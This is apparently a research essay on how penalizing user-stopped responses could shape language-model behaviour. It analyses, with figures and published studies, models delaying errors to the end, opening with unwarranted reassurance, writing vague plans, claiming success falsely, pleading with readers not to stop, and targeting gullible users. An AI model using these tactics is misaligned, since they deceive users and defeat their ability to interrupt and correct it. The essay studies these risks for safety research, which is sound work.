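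Deleting stopped responses from the training data can create a different bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two actions. Before discounting, the first is worth 1/3 on average and the second 1/2, so the agent should choose the second. But the first sometimes leads to a situation where an interruption always occurs. If the developer deletes those episodes, the first action appears to be worth 2/3 in the remaining ones, and the agent learns to prefer it, which makes interruptions more common.

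If finished responses score +1 and stopped ones score −1, deleting the stopped responses would leave only scores of +1. Every score would equal the average, so the model would learn nothing. Deletion introduces a bias when the developer also scores quality. Suppose a style of answer is wrong half the time and readers always stop the wrong answers. After deletion, only the correct answers remain, so the style appears to be always correct.

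### An incentive is not necessarily a goal

An incentive to avoid stops is a property of the training objective, and it doesn't imply that the model has a goal of avoiding them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit from influencing an event, from intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. Both require the event to lie on a causal path to the agent's utility, so finding such a path isn't enough to distinguish them.

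The simplest outcome would be a stylistic habit. Suppose the model sometimes begins with a sentence that readers like, and they stop those responses less often. Training then makes the sentence more likely, and after many updates the model uses it routinely. The model can learn this habit without representing the button, the reader's patience or the possibility of an early end. Pressing stop ends generation, so the model receives no signal of the stop within that response.

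The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the model led to it, and that the model need not come to value the reward itself. Reward for picking up trash, for example, strengthens the processes that recognize and collect trash. By the same reasoning, a stop penalty would strengthen whatever processes produced the responses that readers didn't stop. The model could still develop a goal of avoiding stops, because language models have learned from human writing what stop buttons are and why someone might want to avoid them. If such reasoning influenced the text and led to fewer stops, training could strengthen it too.

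A habit and a goal could produce the same sentences in ordinary use, so telling them apart requires changing the circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. To test a trained chatbot, researchers could keep its weights fixed and compare its answers to two prompts that are identical except that one allows stops and the other says the reader will receive the whole answer at once and cannot stop it. A habit of discouraging stops would probably appear in both answers, while a model pursuing a goal would have no reason to discourage a stop that could not happen. The weights should stay fixed because retraining under a new rule could also change a habit.

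A model that found a new way to avoid stops would be stronger evidence. For example, if a model trained only on chat later gained access to the product's settings and disabled the stop button without being asked, a learned phrase could not explain that behavior. Researchers could also look for an internal representation of being stopped and test whether the model still avoided stops after they altered it. No single result would be conclusive, since a change in the prompt might affect the style for unrelated reasons.

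Çağatan and Zhao show that behaviour alone can be misleading. They gave language models a text version of the off-switch grid without explaining its rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did not resist interruption and scored about as high as possible on the hidden safety measure. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up." A model could equally learn to avoid interruption without understanding it.

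Whether the avoidance is a habit or a goal affects what a remedy can achieve. If it is a habit, removing the stop penalty ends the reinforcement, although the learned phrases may remain until further training changes them. A goal could survive the removal of the penalty and lead to new behaviour. Yudkowsky (2017) notes in *Interruptibility* that work like Orseau and Armstrong's addresses only what a system learns after an interruption. It does not cover a system that foresees the first interruption and acts to prevent it.

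## Reassurance at the start and errors at the end

The stop penalty also affects the order of material in a response. The chance of completion is the product of the chances that the reader lets the response continue at each gap between chunks, so a sentence that makes readers want to stop can lower that chance more when more gaps follow it. Visible errors should therefore collect near the end of responses, and reassuring statements near the start.

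A visible error is a mistake that the reader can notice while the text is appearing. If an answer arrives in four chunks, the reader can stop it at any of the three gaps between them. In this example, the probability of a stop is 2% at each gap before an error has appeared and 30% at each gap afterward.

| Position of the error | Stop probability at the three gaps | S | Expected score | Cost of the error |
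|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.34 | −0.31 | 1.20 |
| Chunk 2 | 2%, 30%, 30% | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.92 |
| Chunk 3 | 2%, 2%, 30% | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Chunk 4 | 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0 |
| No error | 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.94 | 0.88 | |

A mistake in the first chunk lowers the score by 1.20 points, while the same mistake in the last chunk has no effect on it. What a model learns depends on whether it can rearrange the answer. If the order is fixed, training puts the most pressure on mistakes in chunk 1 and none on those in chunk 4. Errors become rarer overall, but a larger share of the remaining ones are at the end. If the order is flexible, the model can raise its score by leaving the parts it often gets wrong until last. Moving an error from chunk 2 to chunk 4 raises the score by 0.92, as much as removing it would. A coding agent could likewise save its riskiest edits for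 the end.

The rule also discourages corrections. If the model makes a mistake in chunk 4 and adds a fifth chunk to correct it, the reader gets a fourth chance to stop, with a 30% probability of doing so. The expected score falls from 0.88 to 0.32, so the model scores higher by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

### When a late error pays

These figures rest on the assumption that one error makes the reader more likely to stop at every later gap. If the reader instead reacts only once, the stop probability rises to 30% at the gap right after the error and then returns to 2%. An error in chunk 1, 2 or 3 then gives the same S, 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.67, and the same score of 0.34. An error in chunk 4 still doesn't lower the score, but only because no gap follows it. If every answer ended with a harmless fifth chunk, such as an offer of further help, an error in any of the first four chunks would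 give the same score.

Late errors therefore score higher only if something else favors them, such as lasting doubt. A reader who has seen one mistake may distrust everything after it. Later errors can still score higher even if this doubt fades. If the extra 28 points of stop probability halve at each gap, errors in chunks 1, 2 and 3 score 0.07, 0.15 and 0.34.

Research on trust gives this assumption mixed support. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants who knew the subject began with low trust if they saw the system's errors first, and only 8 of 27 described even a slight increase later. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people trusted an AI system less in later tasks after relying on it had hurt their results. But in *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a bathing-assistance robot fell when it began making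 errors, then recovered almost completely even though the errors continued. All three studies followed trust over a series of tasks or trials, and nobody seems to have measured how long doubt lasts within a single streamed answer.

Slow reactions also favour late errors. If readers notice each mistake one chunk late, errors in chunks 3 and 4 both go unpenalized, even without lasting doubt. The delay can be much longer. The Git answer in the earlier example arrived at 15 tokens, or roughly 11 words, a second, but many people read only about four words a second. At those speeds, a 400-token answer would finish after 27 seconds, when someone reading in order had covered only about a third of it. They would read any mistake in the other two thirds too late to stop the response.

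Attention also matters, since Chang and colleagues found in gaze recordings that people look more at the early part of a response than at the rest, though page layout also affects where they look. If readers notice 90% of errors in chunk 1 but only 50% of those in chunk 3, and react only once, an error scores 0.40 in chunk 1 and 0.61 in chunk 3. Tiredness could also have the opposite effect, since a tired reader may have less patience with an error and give up sooner.

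### Text after the last possible stop

An error in the final chunk is free for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on the reader's doubts or attention. Once the third gap has passed, the response will score +1 whatever chunk 4 contains. With a baseline b, the expected update from any token in that chunk is

$$(1-b)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; (1-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; 0$$

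The sum is over every token a that the model could write next after the text s. It equals zero because the probabilities add up to 1 however the weights change.

This result holds on average, not in each update. With a baseline of 0.8, a completed response enters the update at +0.2 whether its last sentence is true or false. An update on a response that ends with a false sentence therefore makes that sentence more likely, but over many responses the effects of true and false endings cancel. The penalty thus neither corrects the error nor favours it. The result covers the wording of the last chunk but not the decision to end there, because another chunk would add another gap.

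Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a general version of this result for safety training. The expected gradient at each position depends on how strongly the token chosen there affects the expected harm of the whole response. If the earlier text already settles whether the response is harmful, the expected gradient at later positions is zero. The same proof applies with "stopped" in place of "harmful". Young also shows that positions with little influence on the score get only a weak gradient, so a stop penalty would correct errors slowly wherever few readers could still react.

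Other parts of training can still correct the last chunk. A separate accuracy score would give it a gradient. Accuracy learned in early chunks may also carry over, because a model uses the same weights at every position. Young's remedy adds a term to the objective that rewards the model, at every position, for turning back from harmful text. The equivalent for stops would be any score that depends on the content at the end of the response.

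### Reassurance before an error

Reassurance can raise the score by making readers more tolerant of a later mistake. With an error in chunk 2, the four-chunk answer scores −0.04. If chunk 1 includes the sentence "This is the standard method and it is safe to run", and this halves the chance of a stop after the error from 30% to 15%, S becomes 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.71 and the expected score rises to 0.42. Removing the error would raise the score to 0.88, so the reassurance adds about half as much as correcting the error would.

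The sentence doesn't raise the score of an answer without errors. If it takes up a chunk of its own, the extra gap lowers a correct answer's score from 0.88 to 0.84, while the flawed answer's score still rises from −0.04 to 0.39. Adding the sentence therefore raises the average score if more than about 8% of such answers contain the error. The model gains most from reassuring readers about the subjects it most often gets wrong, where reassurance is least justified.

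The halving is an assumption, and no experiment seems to have measured the real effect. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* partly supports it, since good first impressions gave people a reason not to give up on the system when it later made mistakes. But the system made those impressions by being right, and a promise alone may do less. A promise could even backfire, because someone who has just read that a command is safe may be more annoyed to find a mistake in it. The penalty favours reassurance only if it makes stops less likely. If the sentence instead raised the stop probability after the error to 45%, the score would fall to −0.41 and training would discourage the sentence.

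### Useful and deceptive order

Good writing often starts with the main point, so an early confident sentence is not in itself a warning sign. This order helps people who stop partway through, as long as the rest of the response would support what they have come to believe. An opening is deceptive if it keeps people from stopping the response by making them believe something that the later text or the facts would contradict.

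The earlier Git answer could avoid some stops by holding the command back until the end, and the four-chunk example shows how much this could raise its score. Suppose the Git command appears in chunk 1 and, at each of the three gaps, 10% of the remaining readers stop because they have what they need. The expected score is 0.46. If the command appears in chunk 4 and only 2% of the remaining readers stop at each gap out of impatience, the score is 0.88. The advantage would disappear only if impatient stops reached 10% at each gap. Because readers leave after getting an answer or seeing an error, the penalty pushes both towards the end. At the start, it favours text that gives readers no reason to leave, such as reassurance.

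Caveats are harder to judge. The command `git reset --hard HEAD~1` removes the last commit from the current branch, but it also discards uncommitted changes to the files Git tracks. If an answer gives the command in chunk 1 and this warning in chunk 4, people who read everything will see the warning, but someone who copies the command and leaves could lose work. The warning belongs beside the command because it could change what the reader does. A note that the output looks different in older versions of Git can safely come last. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of caveat, and it favours putting the warning last if the warning makes people stop the response.

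A coding agent that writes "all tests pass" above a long test log may save the user time. But if the log shows that the agent skipped three failing tests, the sentence discourages the user from reading far enough to find that out. And if the agent wrote the sentence before running the tests, it was only a prediction, even if it turned out to be true.

Automated checks may miss this kind of false success too. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. In two thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task as a success, and the share was at least 48% for every judge. The benchmark did not test whether an opening claim of success made this error more common.

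A plan gives the user a chance to object before the agent has changed anything, but only if it is specific enough for the user to spot a mistake. Someone who needs the old user table would know to stop an agent that wrote "I'll replace the login library and delete the old user table." They would find nothing to object to in "I'll review the login code carefully and make the necessary improvements," even if the agent intended to delete the same table. Under the penalty, a specific plan lowers the score when it reveals a bad idea and the user stops the agent, so training would favour vague plans.

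Researchers could distinguish a useful order from a deceptive one by showing people the same chunks in two orders, recording who stops, and then asking what they believe or would do next. If one order leads to fewer stops and less accurate beliefs, it is deceptive. A log of stops doesn't include what people believe or would do next.

### Reviewers with limited time

The closest published experiment tested whether training on approximations of human approval makes mistakes harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write Python programs. The first model's reward came from models trained to imitate human judgments. The second model's reward depended on whether its programs passed the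 two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. The team sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run. Neither group supplied the training reward, so the experiment tested whether a model trained on a substitute for human approval would also mislead real people.

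| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more accurate. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes reviewers looked for first. One of its programs passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's clearer program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a reviewer tried.

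This finding resembles the prediction about late errors, because training removed mistakes only where people looked. But the reviewers saw finished outputs, so they could not stop a response partway, and the study did not examine where in a response the mistakes fell.

There are also serious doubts about the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passages. Neither the model nor its grader could usually tell which answer was right, so the model could gain reward only by sounding correct.

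Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. With the newer model and the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but this form of reward hacking was still absent. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. They also found that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

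The critique weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training on paid annotators' judgments. The critique's relevance to a stop penalty is less clear. People often ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answer, so they too may be unable to tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for user feedback creates incentives to mislead users, and they note that this has happened in deployed products.

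### Why training changes openings most

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training to see where in a response the training changed them. On harmful answers, the probabilities assigned by the two versions differed most for the first few tokens and much less for later ones.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found the same pattern in general preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They also trained reward models on only the first part of each response. On one dataset, average accuracy was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with the first 40% and 69.9% with the first quarter. Accuracy was also similar for responses written by people, at 70.1% with full responses and 70.6% with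 the first half. But accuracy fell on some types of example. On the first dataset, using half of each response lowered accuracy on ordinary chat examples from 81% to 73%, so the later text did contain useful information there.

One explanation, from Young's result, is that the opening of a response often determines its score. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise attribute the pattern to a training signal that weakens as a response goes on.

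However, training can change openings most even when the reward depends on the end. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team studied models trained on mathematics problems, with rewards based on a program's check of their answers. More than 83% of token positions hardly changed under one training method, and more than 98% under another. The average change was largest near the start, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. The team links the early changes to choosing an approach to the problem, and the late ones to formatting the answer and deciding when to finish. An opening can steer everything after it, so a large change there doesn't show that training neglected the rest.

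Training sometimes changes later positions too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged form of DPO and measured how strongly it suppressed unsafe text. At positions 20–100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and found changes that lasted well beyond the opening on safety questions, with little change on general ones. These results are consistent with Young's proof, which covers only positions where the text so far has already settled the score. DPO, for instance, learns from complete stored responses, so it can change the probabilities of later text that the current model would rarely reach.

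This research makes it fairly plausible that a stop penalty would lead to reassurance at the start, because preference training readily changes openings and a short opening can affect every later gap. It gives less support to the prediction about late errors. None of these studies used stops as a reward signal or measured whether mistakes moved towards the end.

### Complaints after the end

Users may complain about a late error in their next message, as Claude Code users often did in the SWE-chat data. Those complaints help only if the developer scores them too, and the simple stop penalty does not include them.

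Suppose a complaint changes the score of a completed response from +1 to −1, and half of the people who reach the end of a flawed answer complain. If nobody complains about correct answers, they still score 0.88, while an answer with an error in chunk 4 now scores −0.06. This restores the gradient on the last chunk, so training can correct it. But an answer with an error in chunk 1 scores −0.66, so moving the error to the last chunk still raises the score by 0.60 points, half of the original advantage. If the complaint rate is the same for every error position, the advantage disappears only when everyone who reaches the end of a flawed answer complains.

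The requirement is weaker if people complain mainly about late errors, perhaps because those who read past an early error have decided to tolerate it. If nobody who continued past an error in chunk 1 complained, a 64% complaint rate for errors in chunk 4 would make the two positions equal. In general, an error's position stops mattering when the chance that a reader stops the response or complains is the same wherever the error appears.

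A developer could give complaints more weight instead. If one reader in five complained about a late error and nobody complained about an early one, each complaint would have to subtract about 6.4 points for an error in chunk 4 to lower the average score as much as an error in chunk 1. A penalty that large would also fall on good responses whenever users changed their minds or complained unfairly, and it wouldn't catch errors that nobody notices. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs, even though they earned more for correct judgments.

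An automated scorer that reads the whole response can catch some of the errors that readers miss. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false or harmful statements at different points in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and put matching harmless statements in the comparison versions. A reward model that outputs a single score was best at catching errors near the end. GPT-4o, which they asked to judge the responses in words, did better with errors at the beginning or end than in the middle. Both scorers did comparatively well at the end, where the stop penalty is weakest. A log normally contains the full text of every completed response, so a developer could run this kind of check on the responses in which a late error would otherwise earn +1.

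## Text that discourages the reader from stopping

A stop penalty can also reward text that makes people less willing to press stop but doesn't improve their opinion of the answer. Suppose a reader doubts a set of instructions and then reads, "The most important step is the last one." The reader still has doubts but now has a reason to let the response finish. A reassuring opening, by contrast, makes the answer itself seem more reliable.

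Interface researchers use the term "dark pattern" for a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to language models, and one of its categories covers outputs that steer people towards prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction. Giving readers a false reason to continue would fit that category, though a true reason may be helpful. A log of stopped responses would look the same in either case.

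### Five forms and their honest twins

At least five kinds of text could discourage stops. Each has an honest twin, which looks similar but serves the reader.

| Form | Example | Honest twin |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "Keep reading, because the fix that usually works is at the end." | The fix is there, and it depends on the earlier steps. |
| Request to wait | "Please let me finish before you decide." | The answer has covered the benefits of a drug and is about to cover its dangers. |
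| Warning of loss | "If you stop me now, you'll lose the work so far." | A coding agent has written half of a file that the program needs. |
| Flattery | "Few people ask such a sharp question, so I'll give you the full picture." | "You were right to make a backup. Keep it until step 4." |
| Dense text | One long command that chains nine operations without explanation | A command that has to be long, with a note on what each part does |

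Dense text is a borderline case because it may keep readers from forming doubts before the response ends, whereas the other forms give a doubtful reader a reason to wait. It could also make people more likely to stop the response, since they may find it unreadable.

None of these has to work on many people to raise the score. The ten-chunk answer with a 5% stop probability at each gap has an expected score of 0.26. Adding a promise as a separate chunk at the start gives the answer ten gaps instead of nine. The promise offsets the extra gap if it lowers the stop probability to about 4.5%, which means persuading roughly one in ten of the people who would have stopped at each gap to keep reading. If it halves the stop probability to 2.5%, the expected score rises to 0.55.

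Whether text that discourages stopping is honest depends on the facts. For example, a warning about lost work can be honest when a coding agent is halfway through rewriting a settings file, because stopping then may leave a program that won't start. A user who knows this can choose a better moment to stop. In an ordinary chat, the text already on the screen usually stays there after a stop, so the same warning would be false.

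A model can create the circumstances that make its warning or promise true, so checking whether the statement is true is not enough. For example, an agent that edits a file directly can accurately warn that stopping it partway could damage the file, but it could have avoided that risk by writing a new file separately and swapping it in at the end. Likewise, a chatbot can truthfully promise that the one command the user needs is coming later because it has held that command back. It therefore also matters whether the order or method has a purpose other than keeping the reader from stopping the model.

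A developer could test for this by removing the sentence for a random half of readers. If more of them stop than in the other half, the sentence was discouraging stops. To learn whether the sentence was also useful, the developer would have to ask the people who kept reading whether the rest was worth their time, and check whether those who stopped missed anything they needed.

### Models trained on simulated feedback

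There is evidence on what models learn from users' ratings, but not on what they learn from stops. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, selected those with the best and worst ratings, and trained the model to produce more responses like the best and fewer like the worst. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each example, which could also come from a log of stops.

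They built four settings:

- In therapy-talk, a user described a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs.
- In booking-assistance, the model tried to make a reservation with a tool that returned an error, which the user could not see.
- In action-advice, a user asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, and the result affected the user's later ratings.
- In political-questions, a user asked about a contested subject in a way that suggested an opinion.

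Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, left out the risks of dangerous choices and agreed with extreme political views. When helping with bookings, it learned to say that it had made a reservation when the tool had failed. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the booking, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

Those further questions most closely resemble a request to wait, because they keep the user in the conversation and postpone the bad news. The false confirmations are also relevant, because they give users no reason to stop a streamed answer, while an honest message that the booking system is down might lead some to stop it.

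Users rate a response after it is finished, but they stop one before seeing the rest. A rater can check whether the response kept its promise about the ending, and give it a thumbs-down if it didn't. Under the stop penalty, a response that breaks such a promise has already received +1 by the time the reader reaches the end. Experiments with ratings may therefore understate how well empty promises would do under a stop penalty. They may also overstate the value of a false booking confirmation, because a good rating requires a pleased user, whereas avoiding the penalty requires only that the user not press the stop button.

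### Targeting the people it works on

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made therapy-talk more realistic by having only a minority of users, whom they call gameable, reward it. The model's prompt included notes from past interactions that described some users as gullible and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while behaving appropriately with the others. In one example, two users described the same problem with anger. The model offered to help the independent user find the causes of the anger, but told the gullible user that his family and staff were to blame.

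Training could reinforce a plea not to stop even if it annoys most readers. Suppose a request to wait persuades 2% of readers and irritates everyone else. If the model added it to every answer, stops would become more common and training would discourage it. But if the model could recognize the 2%, adding the request only for them would raise its score. The average over all users might barely change, so a developer could easily miss this behavior.

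Standard tests missed much of the harm in the experiments. Many of the trained models scored about the same as before on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and on one test of toxic language. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. They mixed safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. In therapy-talk this did little to reduce the harmful advice, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was best in every setting. In booking-assistance, filtering could prevent the false confirmations, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking. When one user wondered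 whether a weekend of subtitled films would be tiring, the model suggested trying a shorter film first. A filter for text that discourages stopping might fail similarly, removing "please don't stop" but leaving subtler suspense.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what a model can learn from such users, but not how common they are. This is less of a problem because it was enough for 2% of users to be like this, though the result still depended on clues that identified those users.

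### A replication with other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

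Models again learned to exploit gameable users, but the effect of size depended on the setting. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited them less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The role the prompt gave the model explained part of this difference. When the researchers changed the action-advice prompt to describe the chatbot as a therapist, larger models were no longer worse. The correlation came close to the one in therapy-talk only after the researchers also stated in the prompt that users were vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style that revealed who wanted validation. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle clues.

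Safety training gave some protection. In therapy-talk, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to on-policy training, which can reinforce only what the model already writes. Their method compared five responses to the same prompt, so a harmful strategy had to appear among those five to have any effect. Williams and colleagues had picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, which made it easier for a rare but successful lie to enter training.

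A plain stop penalty gives a response with a successful plea the same small positive weight as every other completed response, so a plea that the model almost never writes would spread slowly at first. Phrases such as "the key point is" start out more common, and they are also less likely to look suspicious.

Low rates of bad behaviour before training offer little assurance of low rates afterwards, however. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, treated the two groups alike before training on therapy-talk, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up more exploitative than the two smaller models. These results also come from simulated feedback, and a second language model agreed poorly with the one that supplied the rewards.

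### Reactions from real users

Meta has published results from real users based on a different signal, the heart emoji that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts, then used the predicted chance of a heart as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

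| Weight on the heart predictor | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts were very rare to begin with, so the 28% rise amounts to about 280 more per million replies. The responses' predicted helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also learned to say goodbye at the wrong time because farewells attracted hearts. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot answered one user's greeting with a farewell, and in another conversation it said "bye" after every unclear message. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

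This result shows a model picking up a stock phrase because the phrase went with the reward. A stop predictor could lead a model to pick up "the most important step comes last" in the same way, even in answers whose last step is trivial. The result doesn't show that feedback training generally makes chatbots try to hold on to users, since saying goodbye does the opposite. The live test also suggests that a rise in how often a phrase appears might be an early warning. At the lower weight, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, but the share of replies with "bye" had already almost tripled.

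### Predicting whether a user will continue

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, describes 15 versions of a model for social chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the team's predictors, which seems closer to a stop signal, estimates the chance that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a response.

The predictor favours responses that people reply to, including those that end with a hook, while the stop penalty favours responses that people don't interrupt. The user who stopped the Git answer and typed "just the command please" continued the conversation, so the response would count as a success for the predictor and a failure under the stop penalty. The reverse would be true if someone read a complete answer and left satisfied.

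For some of the training data, the team generated several candidate responses to a prompt and kept the best one. They ranked the candidates mainly by the score from a model of human annotators' preferences, but the continuation predictor also contributed. They did not use the predictor as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. The best versions raised one measure of how widely people used the product by 8.8% and one of how deeply they used it by 19.4%, but these gains reflect the whole process and are limited evidence of the predictor's own effect.

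Nie and colleagues thought predictors of user behaviour were too easy to exploit to use as direct optimization targets. Some of their reasons apply to thumbs-up reactions, which people tend to give at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Others could apply equally to stops. Positive signals were more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, so a predictor could score well based on the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the response. Predictors also relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages.

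Another difficulty is that hiding pleas from a scorer might not be enough if the conversations used in training already contain them. The same team removed emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward their use, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. It now tracks such features, including stock phrases, in both its training data and the model's output. A developer who trained on stops could track promises and requests to wait in the same way.

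### Companion apps and goodbyes

Some products already use text that discourages people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six apps that offer chatbots for company or emotional support. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot, then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people classified them.

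In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, hints of something interesting to come, and role-played attempts to physically hold the user back.

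The study does not show that training caused these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from optimization, the developers' instructions to the model or side effects of fine-tuning. User-created characters on several of the apps are another possible source. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five, although its developer has openly described using reward models to lengthen conversations. The ranking therefore doesn't support a simple link between training for engagement and manipulative goodbyes. Such training could still have contributed, since the app may have changed by the time of the audit and less is known about the other companies' methods.

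The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye when the program told them to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
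| Role-played physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea of emotional need | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell, and the hint worked best by a wide margin. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, explained part of its effect. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In a sample of people who replied to one of the tactics, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

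The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to stops. People had to reply to the hint to learn what it was about, while the neutral farewell gave them nothing to answer. Participants were also told to say goodbye, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave. Many of those who stayed were being polite, and politeness may matter much less for a stop button, which people can press without saying anything to the chatbot.

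Curiosity seems more likely to carry over, because a promise in the middle of an answer requires even less effort from the reader, who only has to wait a few more seconds and doesn't have to write anything. But stopping is also easy, so a reader who loses patience with the suspense can end the answer at once.

Complaints might not reveal this tactic either. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 43 for the hint, 70 for the plea of emotional need and 74 for physical restraint. The difference between the neutral reply and the hint was small enough to be due to chance, even though people recognized the hint as more manipulative. Adding users' complaints to the score would therefore discourage emotional pleas and physical restraint more than hints.

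A companion app can respond to a user's goodbye, but a stop ends the response, so the model would have to discourage it in advance, without information about who was about to press the button. If the user writes again and the product keeps the unfinished text in the conversation, the model's input then includes evidence that this person has stopped it before. Williams and colleagues' model used similar evidence to single out gameable users. A developer could check for such targeting by giving the model the same request with and without an earlier stopped response and comparing how often its output includes a request to wait.

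## What systems trained on human interventions learned

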